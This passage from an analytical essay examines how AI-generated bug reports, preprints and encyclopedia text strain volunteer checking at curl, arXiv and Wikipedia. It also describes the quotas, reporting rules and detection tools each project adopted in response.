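For all of July 2026, the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers took time off, reviewed proposed features, improved documentation and returned to parts of the code they had neglected. Vulnerability reports had been crowding out this work, and counting reports doesn't measure that loss.

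But a pause does not reduce the backlog unless some reporters give up. After the break, the team again faced what Stenberg called an extensive queue. He cleared the inbox in the second week of September, with thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities. "Then the next wave hit", he wrote in *Daniel's week* of September 13, 2026, and half a dozen new reports were waiting.

### New rules in the autumn

In mid-October, curl received about ten reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed. People who disliked AI had been telling Stenberg to ignore anything made with it. He replied that the reports described real problems, and that it would betray users to leave them exposed to a flaw because AI had found it. Some maintainers also sell support for curl and have promised their customers secure releases.

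Since October 26, the team has instead required people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this does not reduce the work per report, but he hopes to share it among more people. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, so reports of high or critical severity stay private. Over the last few years, the team could quickly judge more than 90% of submissions to be below high severity.

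The second measure concerned pull requests, or proposed changes to the code. AI had made these more common too, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand what they were submitting. The project now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI, as he explained in *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026. arXiv limits paper submissions by the month, but curl's limit depends on how fast pull requests are handled, since a contributor can open a third as soon as one of the first two is merged or closed. The limit is a remedy for congestion because it applies to good code as well as bad.

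The team also began to raise the standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. It had discussed dismissing all such reports, but the CVE program has an appeals process, and if curl refused to assign a number to a real vulnerability, someone else would. The maintainers therefore only partly control which reports they must handle.

### Forty-five findings in one email

The AI company Anthropic had found a high-severity flaw in curl, the first since 2023, so the project signed up for its free scanning service for important open-source software. On November 5 it received a single automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

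| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these described the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. Otherwise the findings were good, since 41 of the 45 pointed to something worth fixing. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The project's stricter standard also partly explains the low confirmation rate. As of November 18, eleven of the bugs still had no fix.

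These findings make pollution harder to distinguish from congestion. The 36 bugs were real but wrongly labeled as vulnerabilities, which the team has to handle more quickly than other bugs. Two months earlier, the security company Aisle had sent curl 160 problems that it described as not being vulnerabilities, many of them with fixes. The maintainers chose which ones to fix, in any order and with no deadline, according to *Daniel's week* of September 25, 2026. Aisle's list was more than three times as long as Anthropic's but seems to have caused much less strain. A sender who labels a bug as a vulnerability moves it ahead of other people's work. If many senders do this wrongly, the team can no longer use the label to judge what is urgent, which is pollution of a cue in Levy's sense even though the bugs are real.

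### How far curl is typical

curl is not the only project with this problem. When Stenberg asked other developers in April whether they were seeing more and better reports, people from more than 25 projects said yes, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. He called the poll unscientific, and people with the problem were more likely to answer.

Slop has not disappeared everywhere, either. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which 234 contributors and maintainers estimated that about one in four pull requests was low quality or AI-generated. The estimate was close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors, whose maintainers named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work. The survey question counted good AI code together with bad code of any origin, so the results can't separate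 pollution from congestion. The survey also covers proposed code rather than security reports, which may have improved sooner because a reporter can often test a claimed flaw by running the program.

Good reports can also be duplicates. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-balancing software HAProxy, has seen people report the same flaw several days in a row, presumably because they use similar tools. The second report may be as accurate as the first, but it only gives maintainers the extra work of recognizing the duplicate.

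### Are the old bugs running out?

The surge in reports can also be seen as good news. "Fixing bugs and problems is good", Stenberg wrote in May, at the height of the pressure. By mid-September curl had published 45 vulnerabilities for the year, according to *Daniel's week* of September 18, 2026, and another 24 followed with the October release. With the 19 due on December 9, the total for 2026 would be 88, more than the bounty produced in its first six years. Attackers can use the same AI tools to find flaws, but they can't exploit the ones the team has already fixed in an up-to-date copy.

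On this reading, Hardin's model poorly describes what happened after March. His tragedy requires an act to do more harm than good overall. A report of a serious flaw may take the team a week to handle but spare millions of users an attack, a benefit that far outweighs the burden on the team. The problem is then under-provision, because the maintainers have too little help with valuable work. Stenberg's preferred remedy fits this diagnosis, since he wants the companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers.

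The argument is weaker for trivial findings, where a report may well do more harm than good. Stenberg complains that AI models generate sequences of commands that no real application would use, then report the result as a vulnerability. Fixing these flaws protects almost nobody, but every user who receives the advisory has to deal with it.

The overload may also pass. In Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*, Stenberg said the average vulnerability had been in the code for about eight years when someone reported it. AI may therefore be finding old mistakes from a stock that will eventually run low. Someone suggested to Stenberg that AI reports might level off within a few years, as discoveries from fuzzing (testing programs by feeding them random input) did. In his October slides, he wrote that the wave will probably slow down eventually.

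However, developers add new flaws whenever they change the code, and better tools can find old ones that earlier tools missed. In October Stenberg saw no end to the reports and did not expect them to decrease within several months. The week before November 21 was calmer, with eight reports and no confirmed vulnerabilities, but one week is weak evidence of a decline. Trivial flaws seem less likely to run out than serious ones, because curl's options can be combined in an almost endless number of ways. How many of those combinations count as vulnerabilities depends partly on how the project defines a vulnerability, so a stricter definition may help more than waiting.

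### Can AI do the checking?

In the queue example, the team would keep up with seven reports a week if it could check each one in about 5.7 hours instead of 8. AI could save that much time. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey already use it to help vet contributions, usually to summarize a change or look for errors in logic. People who use AI said it cut their reviewing time by more than 40%. But the time saved shrinks as tasks get harder, and about one in five developers said AI slows them down on the most complex ones.

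Security reports are often hard in this way. Models can now write code that reproduces a flaw, which used to be a difficult part of reporting one, but Stenberg finds them weak at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability and how severe it is. If an automated checker had screened the findings from Anthropic's scanner and tested only whether each problem was real, 41 of the 45 would still have reached the team.

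It also matters who checks the findings. In his slides, Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labor, about 400 times as much as the scan. A company that scans its own software has good reason to filter the results because it pays for both the scan and the review, while a stranger who scans curl pays only for the scan.

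Some senders have started to do more of the checking themselves. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. The system, called MDASH, uses separate AI agents to scan the code, debate the findings, validate them, remove duplicates and try to exploit the flaws (InfoQ, 2026). This filtering spares maintainers most of the noise, but it still leaves an average of more than 16 reports per project. At 8 hours per report, those would take the imaginary team above over three weeks.

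AI has also brought curl more helpers. By late November the project had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any previous year, and five newcomers had each contributed at least ten changes. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026 that the public reports gave people more places to start and that many had at least partial help from AI. Volunteers were fixing the reported bugs. Unlike Hardin's pasture, which stays the same size when more herders arrive, a project's checking capacity can grow if some of the people who add to the queue learn to work on it.

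This takes time from people who are already busy. Stenberg now spends more of his week reviewing newcomers' code. AI bots help with the reviews, but the maintainers still approve every contribution themselves. According to *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026, Anthropic had just sent another 25 low-severity findings, and the team put off all of them until after the next release.

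## arXiv: rationing submissions when polish no longer shows effort

Most research papers can't be checked as quickly as a bug report, which a maintainer can often test by running the program. The people who screen papers have therefore relied partly on how well they are written. arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, known as preprints, usually before peer review. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991, and it is now the main channel for new work in physics, mathematics and computer science.

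Anyone can read arXiv, but volunteer experts moderate submissions. They check that a paper is in the right category, meets ordinary scholarly standards and contains original research that might interest others in the field. This is not peer review. A paper can pass and still be wrong, and its authors get no feedback. Posted papers stay on the record permanently, so moderators have good reason to catch bad ones before they are posted.

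### Two papers a month

On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. It also allows only three active submissions at a time, much as curl limits open pull requests. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the policy a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

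arXiv complained of three kinds of paper, according to Gault (2026): "thin papers of narrow scope", "salami" papers that slice one study into several, and dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Other people's papers could wait days or weeks as a result. But a thin paper may be correct, and so may every slice of a divided study, so the complaint is about congestion as well as pollution.

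Before AI, according to Boboris, there was a "practical limit" on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, much as winter hay limited herds in Törbel, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who were well above the limit.

The quota followed several narrower restrictions. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped considering review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). HKUST Library quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made such papers "fast and easy to write". According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted either type, but moderators had let some in at their discretion. The rule saves moderators work by having these papers checked first by journals and conferences, whose reviewers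 are also short of time.

### What good prose used to show

Fluent writing used to be a quick but imperfect clue to good research. Suppose that moderators receive 50 careful papers and 50 careless ones (invented numbers), and that 40 of the careful papers and 10 of the careless ones are well written. A well-written paper is then careful four times out of five. If a language model polishes all 100, the chance falls to one in two, although the research hasn't changed. Moderators who want to know more have to read further into each paper.

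Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science) between January 2018 and June 2024. They detected AI help by comparing the words in each abstract with those in human-written abstracts and GPT-3.5 rewrites. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a stand-in for quality.

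More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with such signs. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, showed the same reversal.

This is good evidence that complex prose has become a less reliable clue, but weaker evidence that the AI-assisted research was worse. Reviewers who recognized a chatbot's style may have marked papers down for it. The study also did not measure clarity, which is different from the use of long words and sentences.

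Judging papers by their polish was also unfair to careful researchers who write English as a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that language model use was associated with a 43% rise in arXiv papers among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, examined 21.36 million abstracts and found that a recent shift toward more complex vocabulary was stronger among non-native English speakers. They think language models may help more people become scientific authors.

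An honest author who uses AI only to correct the English weakens the link between polish and effort as much as someone who uses it to make an empty paper look substantial. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will now rely more on famous names and institutions, which would undo some of what second-language writers have gained.

### Do language models increase output?

Estimates of how many papers involve a language model depend on the detection method. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) analyzed 1,121,912 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They used shifts in word frequencies to estimate the share of AI-modified text across groups of papers, without labeling individual papers. Their estimates reached 22% in computer science and 9% in mathematics.

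It is harder to tell whether these tools lead people to write more. Kusumegi and colleagues compared each author's output before and after the first month in which the study's detector flagged one of that author's abstracts. They left out core AI research, which was growing quickly anyway. Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to similar authors with no flagged abstracts.

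*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this method can find a gain where none exists. Suppose a detector flags one paper in five at random (an invented rate), and authors' output varies from month to month with no lasting change. The month before an author's first flag contains no flagged papers by definition, and months without flagged papers tend to have fewer papers overall. Under a standard model of random variation, the author's average output in that month is only 80% of normal, so a return to normal looks like a 25% increase.

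Renault and colleagues then replaced the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". The apparent gain was about as large as with the real detector. A smaller gain appeared even when they ran their version of the AI detector on papers from before ChatGPT existed.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the problem was real but denied that it explained the whole result. They tried several comparisons that avoid or allow for it:

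| Comparison | Extra output among users of language models |
|---|---|
| Original estimate for arXiv | 36% |
| Authors flagged in 2023: early 2024 against early 2022 | 17–25% |
| Real detector against random flags at the same rate | 13–20% |
| New users against people who had not started yet or never did | 7% |

The ranges come from looser and stricter detection. The second row may include a general rise in submissions. The estimate in the last row is probably too low, because some people in the comparison group later started using AI and may also have written more. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that language models caused the difference. The safest reading is that AI users wrote somewhat more, but the increase was smaller than originally estimated and involved tools that are now more than two years old.

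### The doubling in mathematics

Contaldi (2026) counted arXiv submissions instead of using AI detectors. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year between January 2022 and November 2025, roughly their historical rate, so chatbots had no visible effect on the number of papers in those fields. This is compatible with a small gain per user. If a fifth of authors (an invented share) each wrote 7% more, the total would rise by only 1.4%.

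Between December 2025 and September 2026, arXiv submissions outside computer science ran 17% above their earlier trend. The change followed the release of AI agents that could work on long tasks with little supervision. Mathematics papers not also listed under computer science more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Yearly growth rose from 4% to 22% in theoretical particle physics but fell from 14% to 11% in experimental particle physics.

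Contaldi thinks AI agents can now do much of the research itself in fields where people can work entirely at a desk. Another clue is that the number of single-author mathematics papers rose by 70% in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while the number with several authors rose by 33%. But these patterns in timing and type of paper don't show which authors used AI, or how many of the new theorems are correct or interesting.

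Contaldi's study is itself an example of fast work that has some value. Claude gathered the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, over about 60 interactions with Contaldi. Contaldi estimates that the work would usually have taken at least a working week. Moderators still have to look at papers like this one, however good they are.

### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. These references are easier to count than weak arguments because a checker can search for the cited work.

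*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection. GPTZero automatically searched 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, and its staff then checked each suspicious citation. They found 100 citations in 53 papers that were probably invented. Three to five reviewers had read each of those papers.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) analyzed every paper from the language-technology conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE technical symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, based on a manual check of suspicious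 references.

Only about 1% of the NeurIPS papers had false references, and a paper with one false reference may still have sound results. It is more worrying that so many expert reviewers missed them. Reviewers evidently don't look up every reference, and before language models they had less reason to.

arXiv now treats such errors as evidence that nobody checked the text. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors risk a one-year suspension for "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as invented references or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. This is a sensible replacement for polish as a clue, since moderators can verify it and second-language writers are at no disadvantage. But it only catches people who are careless with AI. An author can have software check the references before submitting, which makes them accurate without improving the research.

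### When the reviewers use AI as well

Some reviewers are also using AI to save effort. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and on imitations written by a DeepSeek model. They then applied it to reviews of about 500 randomly chosen ICLR papers a year and to smaller samples from the journal *Nature Communications*. It flagged 2 of 1,937 ICLR reviews in 2022 and 392 of 1,961 (20%) in 2025, when it also flagged 12% of the journal's reviews.

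The near absence of flags in 2022 suggests that the detector rarely mistakes older human writing for AI. But it had only two labels, human and AI, although many people write their own reviews and ask a chatbot to improve the wording. *Sem-Detect* (2026) tested detectors on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A detector from Pangram Labs classed 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, while the Sem-Detect tool classed only 5% that way and put 61% in a middle group of human reviews that AI had refined. Nobody knows the true figures. AI involvement is clearly common, but the claim that a fifth of reviews come entirely from a machine depends on the choice of tool.

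A reviewer who secretly has a chatbot write the review saves several hours, but the conference loses the independent judgment it was counting on. The reviewer has the same incentive as Hardin's herdsman. The result is too little checking, which is hard to notice because the conference still receives the expected number of reviews.

Conferences can also use AI openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave each of its 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labeled AI review and produced them all in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones on technical accuracy and research suggestions, among other points. Their opinions may not reflect how many errors the reviews caught.

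### The quota as mutual coercion

arXiv's limit resembles the "mutual coercion" that Hardin wanted, since it restrains everyone and doesn't depend on conscience. The mutual agreement is less obvious. arXiv announced the rule on the day it took effect.

Submissions kept growing under the rule. In October, the rule's first month, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September and 52% more than in October 2025. The total might have been higher without the limit.

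Few people were already above arXiv's new limit. Contaldi found that about two-thirds of the growth in mathematics came from an increase in the number of authors. The 13,536 people who appeared on mathematics papers in September could submit two papers each per month under the new rule if they all had accounts. That would be 27,072 papers, more than three times as many as they actually submitted. At most 23.5% of that month's papers could have exceeded the quota, because the rest had no author with three or more papers.

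This may still be consistent with Dietterich's complaint about a small group of authors, because Contaldi counted only papers publicly available on arXiv, and moderators also spend time on papers they reject. If a few people send many papers that never appear, the quota could save moderators a lot of work without reducing the published total. To show whether this is happening, arXiv would need to report how many submissions it rejects and how long moderators spend on them.

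The limit applies to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns. Large collaborations will probably do this, according to the astronomy blog telescoper (2026). A team of five could submit ten papers a month, but someone working alone only two. The rule is therefore strictest for single authors, whose papers have increased fastest in mathematics.

New accounts are a less obvious way around the quota. Gault reports that since January 2026 newcomers have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. Returning under another name is therefore harder than it was for the people who sent false reports to curl. The rule also disadvantages honest outsiders who don't know anyone who can endorse them. For most newcomers the endorsement is probably a bigger obstacle than the quota, since few people produce three papers in their first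 month of research.

Rejected submissions count toward the limit of two, so a careless paper may use up a place that the author could have given to a better one. This gives authors a reason to hold back weak papers, even when they have much to gain from posting. A commentator in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* says that in fields such as computer science, having a paper on arXiv can itself bring status. But an author also loses a place when a moderator wrongly rejects a good paper.

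Rationing mainly delays productive researchers. Someone who finishes five papers in October can't submit the last until December, unless a co-author has a submission to spare. If the papers are slices of the same study, the author loses little by combining them, and readers gain. The delay is more harmful when the five results are unrelated, especially if other people are racing to publish the same ones.

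Avasthi (2026) objects in principle to arXiv letting its volunteers' hours limit how much science enters the record, at a time when AI and laboratory automation let people finish projects in days. She describes the policy fairly, but removing the quota would not create more moderators. Papers would wait in the queue instead, and careful authors would wait along with careless ones. Her objection is a better argument for expanding the capacity to check papers, so that arXiv can end this temporary quota.

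Software could help with that, but it needs constant upkeep. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that there are plenty of possible tools. The difficulty is testing and installing them, because they soon go out of date as AI changes and authors adapt to arXiv's defenses.

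## Wikipedia: volunteers who remove AI-written articles

arXiv's moderators look at a paper before the public can read it. On Wikipedia, most edits appear as soon as someone saves them, and volunteers check them afterward. A shortage of checkers therefore has a different effect. At curl and arXiv it makes good contributors wait, while on Wikipedia it leaves unchecked text where readers can see it.

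### How an edit reaches the page

Almost anyone can edit most articles on English Wikipedia. When someone saves an edit, automatic filters compare it with known patterns of abuse, which since December 2025 have included signs of AI-generated text. ClueBot NG, a machine-learning program, has checked edits for vandalism since 2010. Volunteers do the rest of the checking. Some go through the list of recent changes, and others follow the articles they know best. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version, so any volunteer can undo a bad edit in seconds.

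New articles get more scrutiny. Many newcomers submit drafts, which volunteers review before they are published. Only administrators, editors given extra powers by the community, can delete a page.

Volunteer review works best when bad edits are easy to recognize. Sage Ross, the chief technology officer of Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, said in September 2026 that editors have usually judged strangers by whether they write coherently and seem to know the subject. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) quotes Ross as saying that AI text "really breaks down those signals". AI text also helps people who want to promote a product or a cause, because they no longer have to work to imitate an encyclopedia's neutral tone.

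### A beetle with the wrong sources

The Wikipedia article on *Estola albosignata*, a species of beetle, once contained AI-written paragraphs that cited sources in German and French. The sources were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different organism, as 林 explains in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (2026).

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers, uses the article as an example. The group began in December 2023, when several editors on the chat service Discord noticed that strange new articles had similar wording. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* reports that the editors reproduced the style with ChatGPT and so learned which phrases to look for. The group's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, which is advice rather than policy, shows what checking an article like the one on the beetle involves.

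A checker usually begins with the prose. In 2023 and early 2024, ChatGPT often used phrases such as "stands as a testament" and added a concluding section. By 2025 the signs were subtler, such as a habit of listing things in threes. No single sign proves that an article is AI-written. An older version of WikiProject AI Cleanup's guide cites research in which heavy users of language models identified AI articles correctly about 90% of the time. Even that accuracy can produce many false accusations. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 new articles are AI-written and that a checker correctly classifies 90% of each kind. The checker flags 18 AI articles and 8 human ones, so nearly a third of the flags are wrong.

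The checker can next use a tool called WikiBlame to find who added a passage, then read that person's other recent edits. Someone who posts five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes almost certainly did not write them by hand.

The checker then looks up the sources. An invented reference is strong evidence that AI wrote the article, but Ellia Lebleu, one of the project's founders, told *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2026 that invented references have become rarer because chatbots can now search for real sources. The beetle article would have passed this test.

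Finally, the checker has to read each source and compare it with the sentence that cites it. Only this step reveals the problem with the beetle, and the checker needs to read German and French or get a good translation. Ross said that linking a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down".

Checking articles against their cited sources is the slowest step. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the AI detector Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 articles from the organization's programs, and about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month of summer 2025 reviewing them. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed the check, typically because a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant-sounding source that did not contain the information.

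If the other articles took as long to check, the same people would have needed about 17 months to review all 3,078. The detector saved them most of that work, but any bad article it missed stayed unchecked. People misread sources too, so the failure rate can't show how much worse the AI text was without the same review of human-written articles.

### Rules that shorten the work

Showing that an article is bad can take hours, so volunteers want grounds for removing it sooner. Editors usually settle a disputed deletion through a public discussion, which can last a week. In August 2025, English Wikipedia added a shortcut, called G15, for pages that plainly came from a machine. The evidence can be a chatbot's reply to its user left in the text, odd technical markers, or references that do not exist or make no sense. An administrator must rule out innocent explanations, such as a typing error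 or a dead link, and may not delete a page just because an AI detector gave it a high score.

Like arXiv's penalty for invented references, G15 mainly catches careless people. It would be a poor fit for the beetle article, whose sources were real.

On November 24, 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline, quoted in Willison (2025), against using language models to write new articles from scratch, but people could still add AI text to existing articles. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed a broader rule in March 2026 and overwhelmingly supported it. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article text, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions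 and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

Earlier attempts at such a ban had divided the community. According to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, said that "the mood was shifting" and cautious optimists were becoming worried. One reason was AI agents, which Lebleu pointed out can work 24 hours a day. That same month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. David Lovett, a veteran editor, still thought the rule too lenient. Editors soon tightened it slightly, replacing "refinements" to one's own writing with "basic copyedits" in the version that appears in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

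The guideline prohibits even correct AI text. This makes sense if checking is the scarce resource, because volunteers can't know that a paragraph is correct until they compare it with its sources. The drawback is that the people most likely to obey are those who would have checked their AI text carefully.

Wiki Education returns some of the work to the contributor. If Pangram flags text a participant has added to a live article, the staff remove it and ask the participant to quote the source passage that supports each claim. Participants who can do this may keep the text, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Like Törbel's rule about winter hay, this makes people put in their own effort first, but it requires paid staff and participants who reply to them.

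A tool called LLM Paste Check works earlier, when someone pastes text into Wikipedia's visual editor. It looks for hidden information that shows the text came from a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. If it finds any, the person can remove the text or keep it and give a reason. The tool has been on by default on English Wikipedia since September 24, 2026, and on the other editions since October 8. It can't recognize chatbot text without this hidden information, and it doesn't check whether the sources support the claims.

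### Did the rules reduce AI writing?

Lebleu worked with Pangram to estimate how much of Wikipedia's new material AI had written. The figures appear in *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), Le Fil IA's summary of the *IEEE Spectrum* interview. AI agents wrote the summary, and the site published it without human review.

| Period | New rule or estimate for English Wikipedia |
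|---|---|
| August 2025 | Speedy deletion of plainly machine-written pages |
| November 2025 | Guideline against writing new articles from scratch with AI |
| Late 2025 | Pangram flags about 20% of new articles and drafts |
| Early 2026 | Pangram flags 15–16% |
| March 2026 | Guideline against generating or rewriting any article text with AI |

Pangram flagged nothing in Lebleu's sample from before ChatGPT. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a recent version flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. The estimates are therefore best read as minimums. They are also much higher than the first published estimate, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, where Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff flagged over 5% of new English articles from August 2024, although they used other detectors. None of these figures measures the AI share of Wikipedia as a whole,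 most of which is older than ChatGPT.

The March guideline can't explain much of the fall, because it came at the end of the period or after it. The two earlier rules came at the right time, but so did new models, and Lebleu does not know whether fewer people were using AI or Pangram was missing more AI-written text. Because the measured share is a minimum, it could have fallen while the true share stayed the same or rose. The share would also have fallen if the number of AI articles had stayed the same while people wrote more by hand. With invented numbers, 200 AI articles are 20% of the total when there are 800 human ones, and 16% when there are 1,050.

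The share of text by Wiki Education's students that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025. The organization began emailing students about flagged text that autumn, and the share fell to just above 10%. This is modest evidence that people stop adding AI text when someone tells them not to. But Wiki Education admits it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses, and some students may have learned to disguise theirs.

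### When the source is machine-made too

Finding and reading a source, the last step in checking the beetle article, is no longer enough to assume that a news source is reliable. The French technology publication Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia contains more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026).

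A sentence that cites one of these sites can pass every test in the cleanup guide, since a person may have written it and the source exists and supports it. This is pollution in Levy's sense, because the site only looks like a newspaper. An AI rewrite of a genuine report on such a site may keep the facts, but the reader can't tell whether any reporter established them.

Cleaning up by site is more efficient than by sentence, because one decision about a site applies to all the references to it. Those 2,187 sites have about 14 references each on average. Wikimédia France, an association that supports Wikipedia, has joined with Next to remove the references and block new ones, and volunteers are working on 31 sites in the 31 days of December 2026. At that average, they would cover only about 430 references, but they can remove many more if they start with the sites Wikipedia cites most. Someone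 still has to find a better source for each claim or delete the claim.

### Software that reads the footnotes

AI can also do some of the checking. A member of the cleanup project has built a tool that compares each of an article's references with the sentence citing it. Lebleu says it makes mistakes but is useful for sorting out obvious cases in bulk. This task seems better suited to AI than judging the severity of a flaw in curl, because the answer is usually on a page that the tool can read. Books and paywalled articles are harder to check. However, Oliver Wunsch, an art historian who has students edit Wikipedia, has noticed that chatbots tend to use free online sources, which are the easiest for software to open.

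A source checker would also help with human mistakes. In a hypothetical article with 20 cited sentences that each take 10 minutes to check, a volunteer would need 200 minutes to check them all. If the tool flagged 5 doubtful sentences, checking only those would take 50 minutes, but the volunteer would miss any errors in the other 15. The partial check is still worthwhile if nobody would otherwise have checked the article.

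Wiki Education recommends AI for finding sources, suggesting missing topics and commenting on human-written drafts. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, thinks AI agents could alert editors to minor news they would otherwise miss, but says the agents can't be trusted to edit directly. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as saying that invented output has decreased in newer models but is still "very, very bad".

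Translation is the strongest case for letting AI write, because someone has already chosen the facts and sources. If an article about a French town exists only in French, a model can produce a readable English version within seconds. But according to the repost *Wikipedia bans AI generated content*, people using language models have introduced errors into translated articles. Wikipedia's rules for AI-assisted translation therefore require editors to make sure the sources support the text. Editors may work on a raw machine translation outside the main encyclopedia, but they must label it for review by someone skilled in both languages.

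### Editions with few editors

That last requirement is hardest to meet in small language editions, where translation would help most. Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, and many have only a few active editors. As a hypothetical example, suppose one of these editions has 3 volunteers who can each check 10 articles a month, and an enthusiastic outsider uses a translation tool to add 300 articles in a weekend. The volunteers would need ten months to check them. In an edition with 1,000 such volunteers, checking them would take 3% of one month's capacity.

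The Greenlandic edition had a similar problem. Kenneth Wehr, who ran it almost alone, found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its articles, often with machine translation. He asked Wikimedia's language committee to close the edition, and it agreed in 2025. The outsiders probably meant well, since there was no money to be made. AI was not the only cause, because the edition already suffered from under-provision, with almost no native speakers among its editors. Easily produced text hid this shortage by making the edition look fuller than it was.

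Larger Wikipedia editions have more volunteers to deal with AI-written articles. In February 2026, almost two-thirds of voters on German Wikipedia supported a broad ban on such articles, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. On Chinese Wikipedia, 林 found that one cleanup project was still a placeholder in October and another was in preparation. Detectors are also less reliable outside English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram caught about 71% of the machine-generated text in a non-English test, while an open detector caught only 36%. Communities with the fewest volunteers to check articles may therefore know the least about how many are AI-written.

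### Crawlers and the servers

Wikipedia also faces overuse in the literal sense. AI companies send programs called crawlers to copy its pages and images, which they use to train models and answer questions. The copying leaves the articles intact but adds to the load on the servers.

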